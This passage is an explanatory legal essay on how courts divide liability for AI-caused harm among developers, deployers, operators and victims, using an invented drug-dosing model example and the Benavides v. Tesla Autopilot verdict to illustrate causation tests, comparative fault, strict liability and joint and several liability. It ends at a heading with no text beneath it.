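# Dividing responsibility for AI harms among developers, deployers, operators and AI systems

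## What is being divided when a harm has several causes

When an AI system helps cause harm, several parties have usually contributed. One company trained the model, another deployed it, and somebody was using or supervising it at the time. Lawyers call dividing one loss among several responsible parties "apportionment", and courts were doing it for car crashes and factory accidents long before AI. They often assign each party a percentage. That percentage can mean several different things, and an invented case helps to distinguish them.

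A software company sells a model that recommends drug doses, knowing that it sometimes makes mistakes when converting units. A clinic adopts the model and switches off the alarm that warns of dangerous doses. A self-employed nurse, whose work at the clinic includes approving each dose, approves them without reading them. One day the model makes a conversion error, the nurse approves the dose, and the patient, who did nothing wrong, suffers an injury that costs $900,000.

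At this clinic, the nurse will stop a wrong dose only if the alarm sounds and the nurse responds to it. Without the alarm, even a nurse who read every dose could not have told that this one was wrong, and a nurse who approves everything unread would have approved it even with the alarm on. So once the model has made its error, either the clinic's lapse or the nurse's is enough to let the dose through.

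### The parties

The developer, here the software company, trains or substantially builds an AI model or system. The deployer, here the clinic, puts the system to use in a product, service or workplace. The operator is the person who works with or supervises the system when the harm happens, such as the nurse or the driver of a car with driver-assistance software. An AI supply chain is the sequence of firms that supply data, models, adaptations and applications before a system reaches its operator.

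Usage varies, and "deployer" is the term most likely to cause confusion. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) uses it for a firm in the middle of the chain that adapts a model for a particular use, and calls a business like the clinic a "user". The European Union's AI Act calls the developer a "provider" and uses "deployer" for what Reed and colleagues call a user.

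Developer and deployer are roles, and one firm can hold both. A hospital group that trains its own dosing model and runs it on its own wards would be responsible for both the conversion error and the silent alarm.

Real chains are often longer than the one in the example. Hopkins, Struckman and colleagues (2025), in *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention*, also include chip makers, cloud companies, data providers and intermediaries. They imagine a hospital where a voice-to-text company updates its transcription model. The update improves the model overall but makes it worse at a few medical terms in certain accents. The faulty transcripts enter patients' records, which another company's sepsis model uses, and that model's warnings become less reliable. The two companies may not know of each other. Even in short chains, as Reed and colleagues observe, developers know how their models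 tend to fail but not how customers will use them, while users may not know about those failures. The dosing example leaves out the difficulty of tracing the fault because everyone can see what went wrong, so any remaining disagreement is about principle.

### Cause, fault, liability and prevention

Suppose a court assigns 30 percent, or $270,000, to the clinic. That figure might concern who caused the harm, who was at fault, who must pay, or who could best prevent the next such injury. People easily confuse these questions, which can have different answers.

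Fault is conduct that falls short of the care the law requires. All three parties in the dosing example are at fault. If the developer had tested the model with every care and nobody could have found the conversion error, the error would still have caused the injury, but the developer would not have been at fault. *Causation in Fact in Omission Cases* (Fischer, 1992) describes a case that depended on this distinction, *Basko v. Sterling Drug*. The patient had taken two of the company's drugs, either of which could have caused the damage to the patient's retinas. The company was negligent in failing to warn about the second drug but not the first, because science could not have revealed the first drug's danger until after the patient had stopped taking it. Fault without causation is even more common. A nurse who approves recommended doses without reading them is just as careless on a day when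 every dose is right, even though nobody is hurt.

Liability is the legal duty to pay for a harm, and it can exist without fault. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce coordinated a non-binding legal statement by Lavy, Munden and colleagues, *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*. According to *AI and liability* (2026), a summary of the final version by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, a hospital cannot delegate its duty to treat its patients safely. If an AI system harms a patient whom the hospital had to protect, the hospital is likely to be liable even if it was not negligent in allowing the system's use. Under the statement's analysis, an AI system has no legal personality, so it cannot be liable for anything, however plainly its error led to the injury. If someone assigned "the AI" 40 percent of the dosing loss, a person or a company would still have to pay that $360,000,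 or the patient would go without it.

Hopkins and colleagues treat prevention and compensation as separate remedies because prevention concerns future harm and compensation concerns past harm. The developer can correct the unit conversion once and protect patients at every clinic that uses the model. The clinic can turn its alarm back on, but this will protect nobody until the nurse starts to pay attention. None of this shows who behaved worst. A jury might well think the nurse was the most careless of the three, but the nurse could not have saved this patient alone. Other people are also prone to the same inattention. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines automation bias as people's tendency to rely on automated systems without enough scrutiny. If the nurse's lapse is of that sort, a replacement may well do the same, and changing how the clinic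 has people approve doses might prevent more injuries than a judgment against one nurse.

Some proposals deliberately combine several of these considerations in one standard. Reed and colleagues suggest that regulators allocate responsibility by each actor's "contribution, knowledge, control, and preventive capacity". These are sensible things to consider, but anyone who wants a single figure from them must decide how heavily to weigh the clinic's control over the alarm relative to the developer's knowledge of the error, and the facts of the accident do not settle that.

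### The but-for test

Causation looks like the most factual of the four matters, and the usual legal test for it is simple. A but-for cause is something without which the harm would not have happened. To apply the test, a court imagines the same events with only one party's lapse removed. The result matters because in English law people are usually liable only for loss that would not have arisen but for what they did or failed to do, according to Slaughter and May's *New statement on liability for AI harms*.

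The model's error passes the but-for test, because the patient would have received the right dose if the model had converted the units correctly. The clinic's lapse fails, because the nurse would have approved the dose even with the alarm on. The nurse's lapse also fails, because the alarm was off and an attentive nurse would have had no warning to heed. So although the clinic and the nurse were both careless, by this test neither caused the injury, because the other's lapse would have let the error through anyway.

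The reason is overdetermination, which means that a harm has more than one set of causes, each enough to produce it. Written as a formula, the dosing example is:

harm = model error AND (alarm off OR nurse inattentive)

One sufficient set consists of the model's error and the silent alarm, and the other consists of the model's error and the nurse's inattention. The harm cannot happen without the model's error, because the error belongs to both sets. If only one of the other two lapses were removed, the harm would still happen, because one set would remain complete.

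In the textbook example, two fires merge and burn down a house that either would have destroyed alone. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law*, the law uniformly rejects the conclusion that neither fire was a cause. In *Financial Conduct Authority v Arch Insurance UK Ltd* (2021), Lord Hamblen and Lord Leggatt of the UK Supreme Court took the same view of two hunters who shoot a hiker at the same moment, each with a bullet that would have killed instantly. They wrote that to say neither hunter caused the death is "manifestly not consistent with common-sense principles". They thought the but-for test more often errs the other way, by counting too many things as causes. For example, a cargo lost at sea would also have been safe but for the decision to build the ship.

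Courts have had much more trouble with failed safeguards, like those of the clinic and the nurse, than with the two fires, which both count as causes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that when two people each fail to prevent a harm, and either failure alone would have been enough for the harm to occur, courts mostly hold neither liable, even when both had a duty to act.

Fischer collected cases of this kind and found them inconsistent. In one, the maker of a prefabricated fireplace had written a clearer version of its confusing instructions but never gave it to the buyer. The carpenter who installed the fireplace did not read most of the instructions that came with it, and the house caught fire. A Louisiana court held that the maker had not caused the fire, since the carpenter would not have read the clearer version, and held the carpenter liable. Fischer points out that the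 but-for test does not support this result. In such cases, the careless reader can likewise argue that reading would have been useless because the necessary instruction was missing.

On Fischer's account, legal scholars have handled such cases no better. H.L.A. Hart and Tony Honoré, who wrote the standard treatise on causation in law, imagined two people who must each turn off a switch to avert a fire. Neither does, and Hart and Honoré regarded both failures as causes. But they also held that an employer who fails to supply safety equipment does not cause an injury if the worker would not have used it. In both cases, as in the dosing example, two precautions were needed and both were missing, and Fischer found the two verdicts hard to reconcile.

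The best-known alternative to the but-for test is the NESS test, short for "necessary element of a sufficient set". Under this test, something is a cause if it is a necessary part of some set of actual conditions that was enough for the harm. On a straightforward reading, all three lapses in the dosing example qualify. Richard Wright, who developed a leading version of the test, applied it differently to a case in which a rental company hires out a car with defective brakes and the driver hits a pedestrian without ever trying to brake. He argued in 1985 that only the driver's failure was a cause, because defective brakes have an effect only when somebody presses the pedal. Fischer replied that failing to press the pedal has an effect only when the brakes work, so one could equally conclude that only the rental company was a cause.

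Decades later, Wright reversed position. Wright (2025), in *Rethinking the Saunders braking case*, holds that the cause is the first omission that left the safeguard unable to work, because nobody can cause a process to fail once it has already failed. The defective brakes would then be a cause, but not the driver's failure to brake. (Wright also corrects the record on *Saunders*, the 1928 Alabama decision behind the example, in which the court found too little evidence that the brakes were defective.) In the dosing example, this rule makes the clinic a cause but not the nurse, because the alarm was already off when the nurse approved the dose.

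The rule is definite, but it lets a careless nurse off because someone else had been careless earlier. The test's own leading advocate has also applied it in opposite directions, so it is not purely factual. This gives some support to Fischer's conclusion that courts have to decide these cases on grounds of policy, or of intuitions that the tests do not capture.

In English courts, a claimant may also sometimes succeed without strict but-for proof by showing that a breach "materially contributed to the damage". According to Mishcon de Reya's summary, this approach applies where no single contribution was either necessary or sufficient, and it could extend to AI harms. That description fits an example discussed in *Financial Conduct Authority v Arch Insurance UK Ltd*, where twenty people push a bus over a cliff and thirteen or fourteen would have been enough. The dosing example fits less well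 because each safeguard lapse was sufficient once the model had made its error.

### When either safeguard would have been enough

Now change one fact. Suppose that the alarm, if left on, would have stopped the wrong dose whether or not the nurse was paying attention, and that a nurse who read the dose would have caught the mistake without any alarm. The parties behave exactly as before and the patient suffers the same injury. The formula becomes:

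harm = model error AND alarm off AND nurse inattentive

All three lapses are now but-for causes, as the table shows.

| What is different | Original case: alarm and attentive nurse both needed | Variant: either one is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Injury | Injury |
| The model converts correctly | No injury | No injury |
| Only the alarm is on | Injury | No injury |
| Only the nurse is attentive | Injury | No injury |
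| The alarm is on and the nurse is attentive | No injury | No injury |

Safety engineers would prefer the clinic in the variant because it had several independent safeguards, so that if one failed, others remained. Bengio and colleagues call this defence-in-depth. In the original case, the clinic had a single two-part safeguard, which failed if either part failed. Nobody is more careless in the variant, and the clinic and the nurse become causes of the injury only because either could have stopped it alone.

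Cases like the variant are common. In *Wayne Tank*, an English insurance case, an employee left untested equipment running unattended overnight. The equipment was defective, and the factory burned down. Lord Hamblen and Lord Leggatt noted that each cause passed the but-for test, because equipment without the defect would not have started a fire, and neither would the defective equipment if it had been switched off.

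Wright analyses a recent crash in Florida in a similar way. A Tesla driver bent down to pick up a dropped phone while pressing the accelerator, which overrode the automatic braking, and the car ran through a T-junction. The jury held both the driver and Tesla liable. Wright considers the car's failure to stop itself a but-for cause, and the driver's inattention another, provided that an attentive driver would have had time to brake. He counts Tesla's failure to make drivers watch the road as a but-for cause only if this driver, when watching the road, would have seen the danger and braked in time.

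In the original dosing example, the full $900,000 of harm depended on the developer's error, and none of it depended on the clinic's error or the nurse's, taken singly. In the variant, the full $900,000 depended on the developer's error, on the clinic's error with the alarm, and on the nurse's failure to read the dose. Adding these amounts gives $2.7 million, three times what the injury cost.

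## How courts divide fault by percentage

Courts avoid this overcounting by fixing the total first, so the shares jurors assign must add up to 100 percent of the $900,000. They do this under comparative fault, a doctrine under which a court gives each party, including the victim, a percentage of the fault. Judges and legislators developed it so that careless victims could still recover some damages, not to sort out long lists of defendants.

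### The old bar and what replaced it

In *Butterfield v. Forrester* (1809), an English case, a man riding fast at dusk hit a pole that Forrester had left across part of the road while repairing a house. A rider taking ordinary care would have seen the pole in time, so the man recovered nothing. Courts in England and the United States made it a general rule that victims whose own carelessness had contributed to the injury, even slightly, got no damages. Judges later made an exception where the defendant had the last clear chance to avoid the accident, but the defendant then bore the whole loss.

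The UK Parliament abolished the bar on claims by careless claimants in the Law Reform (Contributory Negligence) Act 1945, and courts have since reduced such claimants' damages instead of refusing them. Most American states made the change between the late 1960s and the mid-1980s. California's Supreme Court did so in *Li v. Yellow Cab* (1975). Nga Li had turned across three lanes of oncoming traffic to reach a petrol station, and a speeding taxi that had run a yellow light hit Li's car. The trial judge found that Li had been careless and awarded nothing. The Supreme Court rejected the old rule and held that the people at fault should share the loss in proportion to their fault.

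California adopted pure comparative fault, under which a victim who is 90 percent at fault still recovers 10 percent of the loss. Most states use a modified form with a cut-off. Under the 50 percent rule, victims recover only if their share of the fault is below 50 percent. The 51 percent rule also allows recovery at exactly 50 percent. This difference matters because jurors who cannot choose between two parties may well split the fault evenly.

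In the dosing example the patient did nothing wrong, so all these rules give the same result. Suppose instead that the clinic had told the patient to phone at once about any numbness, but the patient felt numb and waited until the next morning. An immediate call would have prevented the injury. The rules now give different results, and the table shows how much of the $900,000 the patient could recover in total from the other parties under each one.

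| Patient's share of fault | Old bar | Pure form | 50 percent rule | 51 percent rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 percent | $0 | $630,000 | $630,000 | $630,000 |
| 50 percent | $0 | $450,000 | $0 | $450,000 |
| 51 percent | $0 | $441,000 | $0 | $0 |
| 67 percent | $0 | $297,000 | $0 | $0 |

If the patient's share of fault rises from 50 to 51 percent, the patient loses $9,000 under the pure form and $450,000 under the 51 percent rule. The court in *Li* rejected cut-offs because they merely moved the "lottery aspect" of the old bar elsewhere. Supporters of cut-offs reply that people mainly to blame for their own injuries should not be able to make a less careless person pay for them. About ten states, including California and New York, now use the pure form. Alabama, Maryland, North Carolina and Virginia still apply the old bar to negligence claims, and nearly all the other states have a cut-off.

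When there are several defendants, the effect of a cut-off also depends on whether the state compares the victim's fault with the defendants' combined fault or with each defendant's share. Suppose jurors assign 40 percent to the patient, 25 percent to the developer, 20 percent to the clinic and 15 percent to the nurse. Most states with a cut-off would compare the patient's 40 percent with the other parties' combined 60 percent, and the patient would recover $540,000. In ordinary negligence cases, Wisconsin compares the victim with each defendant separately. The patient would recover nothing there, because the patient is more at fault than any one of the three. Under that rule, a long AI supply chain is bad for victims, because dividing the fault among more firms makes it more likely that the victim's share is the largest.

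### What the percentage measures

If jurors find the clinic 30 percent at fault, they have compared the clinic with everyone else the law holds responsible. They have not found a 30 percent chance that the silent alarm caused the injury, that the alarm caused $270,000 of the damage, or that the clinic fell 30 percent short of proper care. If the developer were removed from the comparison, the clinic's percentage would go up even though its conduct had not changed.

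Courts compare fault only among parties who meet the law's other tests, including causation. A court that applied the but-for test strictly to the original dosing example would assign the developer 100 percent, because neither the clinic nor the nurse would count as a cause. In the variant, where either safeguard would have been enough to prevent the harm, all three would receive shares. This difference in causation could take the clinic from owing nothing to owing several hundred thousand dollars, before the court considers how badly the clinic behaved.

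Courts also separate out any damage they can trace to one party. If the nurse had dropped the patient on the way to the ward and broken the patient's wrist, the nurse alone would be liable for that injury. Courts use percentages for the damage they can't divide this way.

The fullest American guidance on setting the percentages comes from the American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars whose "Restatements" of the law influence US courts. Section 8 of its *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Apportionment of Liability* (2000) lists two factors. The first is the nature of the conduct that created the risk, including whether the person knew of the risk, was indifferent to it or intended the harm. According to the commentary, this factor also covers how unreasonable the conduct was and what abilities the person had. The second is "the strength of the causal connection" between the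 conduct and the harm, which the commentary says depends on how remote the conduct was from the harm, when the conduct happened, and whether it made that kind of harm likely.

The Institute refers to shares of "responsibility" rather than "fault" because some liable parties have done nothing wrong. It also rejected "causation" because the term would wrongly suggest that an indivisible injury can be split according to how much of it each party caused.

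In the variant of the dosing example, the first factor counts heavily against the clinic, which deliberately switched off a safety alarm. It also counts against the developer, who knew about the conversion errors and sold the model anyway. The nurse may never have thought about the risk, but approving doses without reading them is a kind of indifference. On the second factor, causal connection, the nurse's approval was the last step before the injury, while the developer's decisions may have been made months earlier. The clinic's causal connection also looks strong, because the alarm was there to prevent wrong doses.

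The Institute gives no weights for the two factors. Jurors who cared most about awareness of the risk might assign 35 percent to the developer, 50 to the clinic and 15 to the nurse. Jurors who cared most about the last step might choose 25, 30 and 45. The nurse's share would be $135,000 in the first case and $405,000 in the second, and both juries would have followed section 8. Each percentage is a judgment about how much of the loss a party ought to bear, based on both causation and blame, and two careful people can combine these differently.

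### English and German law

Under the English 1945 Act, a court reduces the claimant's damages by what it "thinks just and equitable", considering the claimant's share in the responsibility for the damage. In practice, judges consider how blameworthy each side was and how much its conduct contributed to the damage. These are close to the American Law Institute's two factors. But English judges usually make the decision themselves and give written reasons, so readers can see how they disagree.

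In *Jackson v Murray* (2015), a Scottish case under the same Act, three courts divided fault differently on the same facts. A 13-year-old girl got off a school minibus on a country road and stepped out from behind it into the path of a car. The driver had seen the bus but had not slowed down from about 50 miles an hour. The trial judge held the girl 90 percent responsible. An appeal court reduced this to 70 percent, and the UK Supreme Court reduced it to 50 percent by three votes to two. The appeals raised the share of damages she could recover from 10 percent to 50 percent.

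Lord Reed, writing for the majority, accepted that no court can reach an apportionment that is "demonstrably correct". The factors cannot be measured precisely. More fundamentally, he thought, the court "is not comparing like with like", because the driver had breached a duty to somebody else while the girl had failed to look after herself. He concluded that appeal courts should accept any figure within a reasonable range, and that 70 percent for the girl was outside it.

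English courts have made some common cases more predictable by adopting standard figures. In *Froom v Butcher* (1976), the Court of Appeal said that people hurt in car crashes while not wearing a seat belt should lose 25 percent of their damages if a belt would have prevented the injuries altogether, and 15 percent if it would have made them considerably less severe. These figures treat similar people alike and save the cost of arguing each case, though they are no more accurate than a jury's.

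German law puts causation first. Under section 254 of the German Civil Code, in force since 1900, when the victim's fault has contributed to the damage, the court considers all the circumstances, and in particular how far one side or the other predominantly caused it. Courts ask how likely each side's conduct made the harm, then adjust for how blameworthy each side was. No fixed share of responsibility bars a claim, though a court can reduce the damages to nothing if the victim's share was overwhelming. Courts also take account of risks that involve no fault, such as the danger inherent in driving a car, so a careful driver who is hit by a careless one may still lose part of the claim.

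The clinic might bear a larger share of the fault under this approach than under section 8. The model made only occasional mistakes, but disabling the alarm removed half of the clinic's only protection against them. A German court would start from a different place than an American jury but would have no less to decide, since it would still have to choose how to compare those probabilities and then how much to adjust the result for blame.

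### Comparing a defect with a careless person

These comparisons become harder when one party is liable without fault. In many places, the maker of a defective product must pay for injuries the defect causes even if it took reasonable care, a rule called strict liability. If the buyer was also careless, a court dividing the loss has to compare the buyer's conduct with the condition of the product. The same problem can arise with AI, because the developer may be sued for a defective system while the clinic and the nurse are sued for negligence.

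The leading American case is *Daly v. General Motors* (1978). Kirk Daly was driving an Opel on a Los Angeles freeway when it hit a metal divider and spun. The door flew open, and Daly was thrown out and died. His family argued that the door latch was defective because its exposed push button could open the door in a collision. General Motors presented evidence that Daly had been drinking, was not wearing a seat belt and had not locked the door.

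Before *Daly*, a plaintiff's ordinary carelessness did not reduce damages in a California strict liability case, but a plaintiff who knew about the danger and unreasonably accepted it recovered nothing. In *Daly*, the state's supreme court replaced both rules with a reduction in proportion to the plaintiff's fault. The change helped people who had knowingly taken a risk and hurt those who had only been careless. Justice Mosk, dissenting, considered it a retreat from the consumer protection the court had pioneered.

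Justice Jefferson, also dissenting, argued that negligence and strict liability can't be measured on the same scale, because negligence concerns how somebody behaved and strict liability concerns what a product is like. Jefferson compared the jurors' task to adding a quart of milk and a three-foot metal bar to get 100 percent.

The majority admitted that the concepts did not fit together neatly but thought a fair result mattered more. It was confident that jurors could divide the loss fairly, and pointed out that courts in shipping cases already compared a sailor's negligence with a shipowner's strict liability for an unseaworthy vessel. It also argued that if the maker also paid the careless user's share, other customers would pay higher prices. The American Law Institute later similarly conceded that the categories are "incommensurate", meaning they have no common measure, but replied that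 courts compare such things all the time, for example when they weigh safety against productivity.

In *Murray v. Fairbanks Morse* (1979), a federal appeals court concluded that jurors should compare how much a product's defect and the user's conduct each contributed to the injury. This avoids comparing blame, but it requires jurors to measure causal contributions, and the American Law Institute doubted that an indivisible injury can be divided that way. In *Roverano v. John Crane* (2020), an asbestos case, Pennsylvania's Supreme Court held that strictly liable defendants should divide the loss equally, since there was no fault to compare. Under the UK's Consumer Protection Act 1987, a court reducing a careless victim's damages treats the defect as if it were the fault of those liable for it.

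The objection is stronger for some defects than for others. Jurors often decide whether a design is defective by asking whether a reasonable alternative would have reduced the danger, which is close to asking whether the designer was careless. If the developer in the dosing example could have corrected the unit conversion with a few days' work, jurors can weigh that omission against the nurse's failure to read. If nobody could have discovered the error but the developer is still strictly liable, jurors have no bad conduct by the developer to weigh. The developer's share would then be close to nothing under the American Law Institute's first factor, but it might be large under the second.

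The courts' reply also supports a ranking of the parties' fault better than it supports exact percentages. People can sensibly conclude that a drunk driver should bear more of a loss than the maker of a poor latch, just as they can prefer one job to another without a common unit for comparing pay with interesting work. They would find it much harder to explain why the driver's share should be 67 percent and not 60. In a large case those seven points are worth millions of dollars, and in a state with a cut-off a single point can determine whether the plaintiff recovers anything.

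### *Benavides v. Tesla*

A Miami jury chose 67 percent in the case about the Florida crash that Wright analysed. On April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving home from work in a Tesla Model S with Autopilot on. Autopilot is driver-assistance software that can steer and control speed under the driver's constant supervision. According to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects Following 70-Page Summary Judgment*, McGee was on the phone to an airline, dropped the phone and bent down to find it. The car ran a stop sign at a T-junction in Key Largo at about 62 miles an hour, in a 45 zone, and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. Naibel Benavides Leon, aged 22, and Dillon Angulo were on a date and standing beside the Tahoe. The crash killed Benavides and severely injured Angulo.

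McGee settled with the plaintiffs, Angulo and Benavides's estate, for an undisclosed sum, which left their claim against Tesla. They argued that Autopilot had three design defects: it worked on roads it was not designed for, although Tesla's instructions told drivers to use it only on divided highways without cross traffic; it did too little to make drivers pay attention; and its automatic braking did not respond to obstacles outside the car's lane. They also argued that Tesla's warnings were inadequate and that the name "Autopilot" misled drivers about what the software could do.

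The evidence about attention concerned both the operator's conduct and the system's design. When McGee ignored the car's warnings to pay attention, the software issued a "strikeout" and switched Autopilot off, but McGee could restore it by shifting into park and back into drive. McGee collected 23 strikeouts in three months, including one on the drive that ended in the crash. Tesla saw these as evidence that McGee refused to heed warnings, while the plaintiffs argued that they showed Tesla's safeguard did not work. One of the plaintiffs' experts testified that a longer lockout would have prevented the crash. Judge Beth Bloom ruled in June 2025 that jurors could accept the plaintiffs' theories about road limits and driver attention, and the case went to trial.

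Tesla argued that McGee alone had caused the crash. McGee had been pressing the accelerator, which overrode the automatic braking, and admitted that paying attention would have prevented the accident. In a motion after the trial, Tesla (2025) maintained that no car on sale in 2019 could have avoided a crash at that speed, and that the plaintiffs' experts were guessing when they testified that different features or warnings would have changed McGee's behaviour. The last point is serious, because Wright's condition for counting the lax monitoring as a cause depends on whether McGee would have behaved differently. But drivers who must look at the road are at least more likely to see a stop sign, and courts leave questions like what McGee would have done to juries.

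In August 2025 the jury found McGee 67 percent responsible and Tesla 33 percent. McGee was no longer part of the case, but Florida law allows jurors to assign a percentage to someone who is not a defendant. The jury valued the plaintiffs' losses at $129 million. The law firm Hanson Bridgett reports that this included $59 million for the pain and suffering of Benavides's parents and $70 million for Angulo. Tesla's 33 percent share of those losses was about $42.6 million.

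| | Jury's figure | Tesla owes |
|---|---|---|
| Compensation for Benavides's death | $59 million | $19.47 million |
| Compensation for Angulo | $70 million | $23.1 million |
| Total compensation | $129 million | $42.57 million |
| Punitive damages | $200 million | $200 million |
| Total | $329 million | $242.57 million |

The other $86.43 million of compensation was McGee's share. Joint and several liability would have let the plaintiffs collect that sum from Tesla too, but Florida has largely abolished that rule, so of that sum they could recover only what McGee had agreed to pay. According to Fortune (2025), Tesla had refused an offer from the plaintiffs' lawyers before the trial to settle for $60 million.

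Punitive damages have a different purpose from compensation, so the jury did not divide the $200 million. Compensation covers a single loss, and another party or the victim must bear whatever one party does not pay. Punitive damages punish one defendant for its own conduct. *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), filed in support of Tesla, notes that Florida allows them only on especially strong proof that the defendant itself acted with deliberate wrongdoing or gross carelessness. McGee's carelessness therefore reduced Tesla's share of the loss but not its punitive damages.

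The 33 percent may still affect the punitive damages indirectly. Florida generally caps them at three times compensatory damages, and the parties disagree about which compensatory figure to use. Bloom used the full $129 million, so the cap was $387 million, well above the award. Tesla and its supporters would use the $42.57 million that Tesla owes, which would lower the cap to $127.71 million. The Chamber argues that under Bloom's approach, a defendant who was 1 percent responsible for a $1 million loss would owe $10,000 in compensation but could face $3 million in punitive damages. It relies on *Coates v. R.J. Reynolds Tobacco* (2023), in which Florida's Supreme Court compared a punitive award with the compensation left after a reduction for fault. Bloom's approach also has some logic, because a second cause did not reduce the harm that Tesla helped to cause. Nobody can show that the percentage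 is correct, yet if Tesla is right about the cap, each percentage point adds $1.29 million in compensation and raises the cap on punitive damages by $3.87 million.

Tesla asked Bloom to overturn the verdict, order a new trial or reduce the damages. It objected that jurors had heard prejudicial evidence about its handling of the crash data, about other accidents and about forecasts by its chief executive, Elon Musk, and that they had awarded Angulo $70 million when the plaintiffs had asked for $54 million. In February 2026 Bloom refused, ruling that the evidence "more than supports" the verdict and that Tesla had raised no new arguments, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). Bloom had already sanctioned Tesla for "willful" and "deliberate" violations. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot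 crash verdict* reports that a researcher had recovered crash data that Tesla had told the plaintiffs did not exist.

Tesla appealed to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit. In July 2026, several business groups and the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia filed briefs supporting Tesla. No decision had been reported by early December 2026, so the court could still overturn Tesla's 33 percent share of the fault, the punitive damages or the finding of liability itself.

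One of those briefs shows how unclear the percentage's meaning is. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a law firm and policy centre that campaigns for free enterprise, points out that the plaintiffs tried the case only on strict liability, which it says "dispenses with fault altogether", and the jurors made no specific findings about Tesla's moral culpability. Yet the Foundation also cites the 67 percent as proof that McGee was primarily at fault. If the jurors were not judging Tesla's fault, their split cannot show that McGee's was greater. They were comparing a driver's behaviour with a car's design, which Justice Jefferson thought impossible.

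The jurors evidently thought badly of Tesla's conduct, since they awarded punitive damages. They could still assign Tesla the smaller share of fault because the percentages are relative. They may have thought McGee's conduct was even worse, or that it was more closely connected to Benavides's death and Angulo's injuries. The percentages don't show which reason led to the split.

### If the driver had been the one injured

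Benavides and Angulo were bystanders who had done nothing wrong. Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* notes that their case was unusual because most fatal Autopilot crashes have killed the drivers. In most states, an injured driver assigned the same share of fault would have recovered no damages.

If McGee had hit a concrete wall, hurt nobody else and suffered a $900,000 loss, and a jury had again assigned 67 percent of the fault to him and 33 percent to Tesla, Tesla would owe him $297,000 under the pure form and nothing under either cut-off. Florida used the pure form when the Benavides suit began in 2021, but in March 2023 its legislature barred most victims who are more than 50 percent at fault from recovering damages. A driver injured in Florida today with a 67 percent share would recover nothing from Tesla, while a bystander hit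 by the same car could still collect Tesla's 33 percent.

The jury might not choose the same percentages, however. Under Lord Reed's distinction in *Jackson v Murray*, a driver who looks away from the road wrongs the people outside the car but is only imprudent with respect to the driver's own injuries. Jurors who took that view might assign an injured driver less than 67 percent. In Florida, the driver would recover nothing unless they lowered the figure to 50 percent or less, and at exactly 50 percent would recover half of the loss. An English court has no such threshold, so a driver held two-thirds responsible would recover a third of the damages.

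## Who pays when several parties are liable

Tesla owes only its own share of the compensation in *Benavides* because of where the crash happened. In Alabama, jurors would not have divided the fault between Tesla and McGee, and Tesla could have owed the whole $129 million, less any credit for McGee's settlement. A party's share of the compensation can therefore differ from its share of the fault, which matters most when another liable party cannot pay.

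In the variant of the dosing example where either safeguard would have stopped the dose, all three lapses are but-for causes, which avoids the dispute about causation. Suppose jurors assign 30 percent of the fault to the developer, 50 percent to the clinic and 20 percent to the nurse, who has no insurance and no money.

Under several liability, each defendant owes the victim only its own percentage of the damages. The developer pays $270,000 and the clinic pays $450,000. The nurse's $180,000 goes unpaid, so the patient receives $720,000.

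Under joint and several liability, the victim may collect the whole recoverable loss from any liable defendant. The patient can demand the full $900,000 from the developer or the clinic, or part from each, but cannot collect more than $900,000 in total. A defendant who has paid more than its share can then bring a claim for contribution against the others who are liable. If the developer pays everything, it can recover $450,000 from the clinic, but its $180,000 claim against the nurse is worthless. The developer therefore bears $450,000, as much as the clinic, although the jurors thought the clinic was considerably more at fault. If the patient had collected from the clinic instead, the clinic would have borne the nurse's share.

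Some places avoid this by dividing a share that nobody can collect among the other parties at fault. The developer has 30 percent of the fault and the clinic has 50 percent, so the developer would pay 30/80 of the nurse's $180,000, or $67,500, and the clinic would pay 50/80, or $112,500.

| Rule | Developer bears | Clinic bears | Patient bears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several liability | $270,000 | $450,000 | $180,000 |
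| Joint and several, patient collects from developer | $450,000 | $450,000 | $0 |
| Joint and several, patient collects from clinic | $270,000 | $630,000 | $0 |
| Joint and several, with redistribution | $337,500 | $562,500 | $0 |

### Contribution

Alabama generally refuses contribution to parties who were at fault, according to Matthiesen, Wickert & Lehrer's *Joint and Several Liability and Contribution Laws in All 50 States* (2018), a survey that the law firm updated in June 2026. Under that rule, a developer who paid the patient would normally bear the entire $900,000.

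In England and Wales, the *Civil Liability (Contribution) Act 1978* lets anyone liable for damage claim a contribution from anyone else liable for the same damage, whatever the legal basis. A clinic that broke its contract with a patient could claim against a negligent developer, for example. The court awards what is "just and equitable" given the other party's responsibility for the damage, from nothing to full reimbursement. The Court of Appeal has told judges to give most weight to responsibility for the damage and only a limited role to factors that did not help cause it, according to Litigation Letter's *Assessing contribution*. A firm that settles in good faith can claim contribution without proving that it was liable, provided that the facts alleged against it would have made it liable if true.

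### Divisible and indivisible harm

All of this assumes that the parties caused a single harm. Suppose that after the overdose another hospital treats the patient carelessly and causes a further $100,000 of harm. That hospital owes at most $100,000, because it did not cause the rest. The developer, the clinic and the nurse may be liable for the extra $100,000 as well as the original $900,000, because the patient would not have needed the treatment without the overdose.

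Lawyers call harm divisible when the evidence gives a reasonable basis for working out how much of it each party's conduct caused. A court can split such harm by cause alone. The original $900,000 injury is indivisible because either safeguard would have prevented all of it, so there is no basis for saying that the clinic caused half of it or the nurse a fifth.

Knowing exactly how much each party contributed may not be enough to divide liability among them. In one illustration from the American Law Institute's second Restatement, two companies spill oil into a stream, one of them contributing 70 percent of it. If the oil makes the water unusable for industry, the companies split the damages 70 to 30. In other illustrations, two companies' oil catches fire and burns down a barn, and each company is liable for the whole barn. The third Restatement is stricter: relative contributions are not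 enough to show that harm is divisible, and whoever claims it is, usually a defendant, has to prove it. That seems right, at least for the barn, because nobody can tell from a company's share of the oil which part of the barn its oil burned.

Sometimes a harm is divisible in theory but nobody can tell how much of it each party caused, as when several farmers' cattle trample and eat the crops in one field. The modern approach is to hold every farmer liable for all the damage, except those who can prove that their own animals did only part of it.

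### Is joint liability fair?

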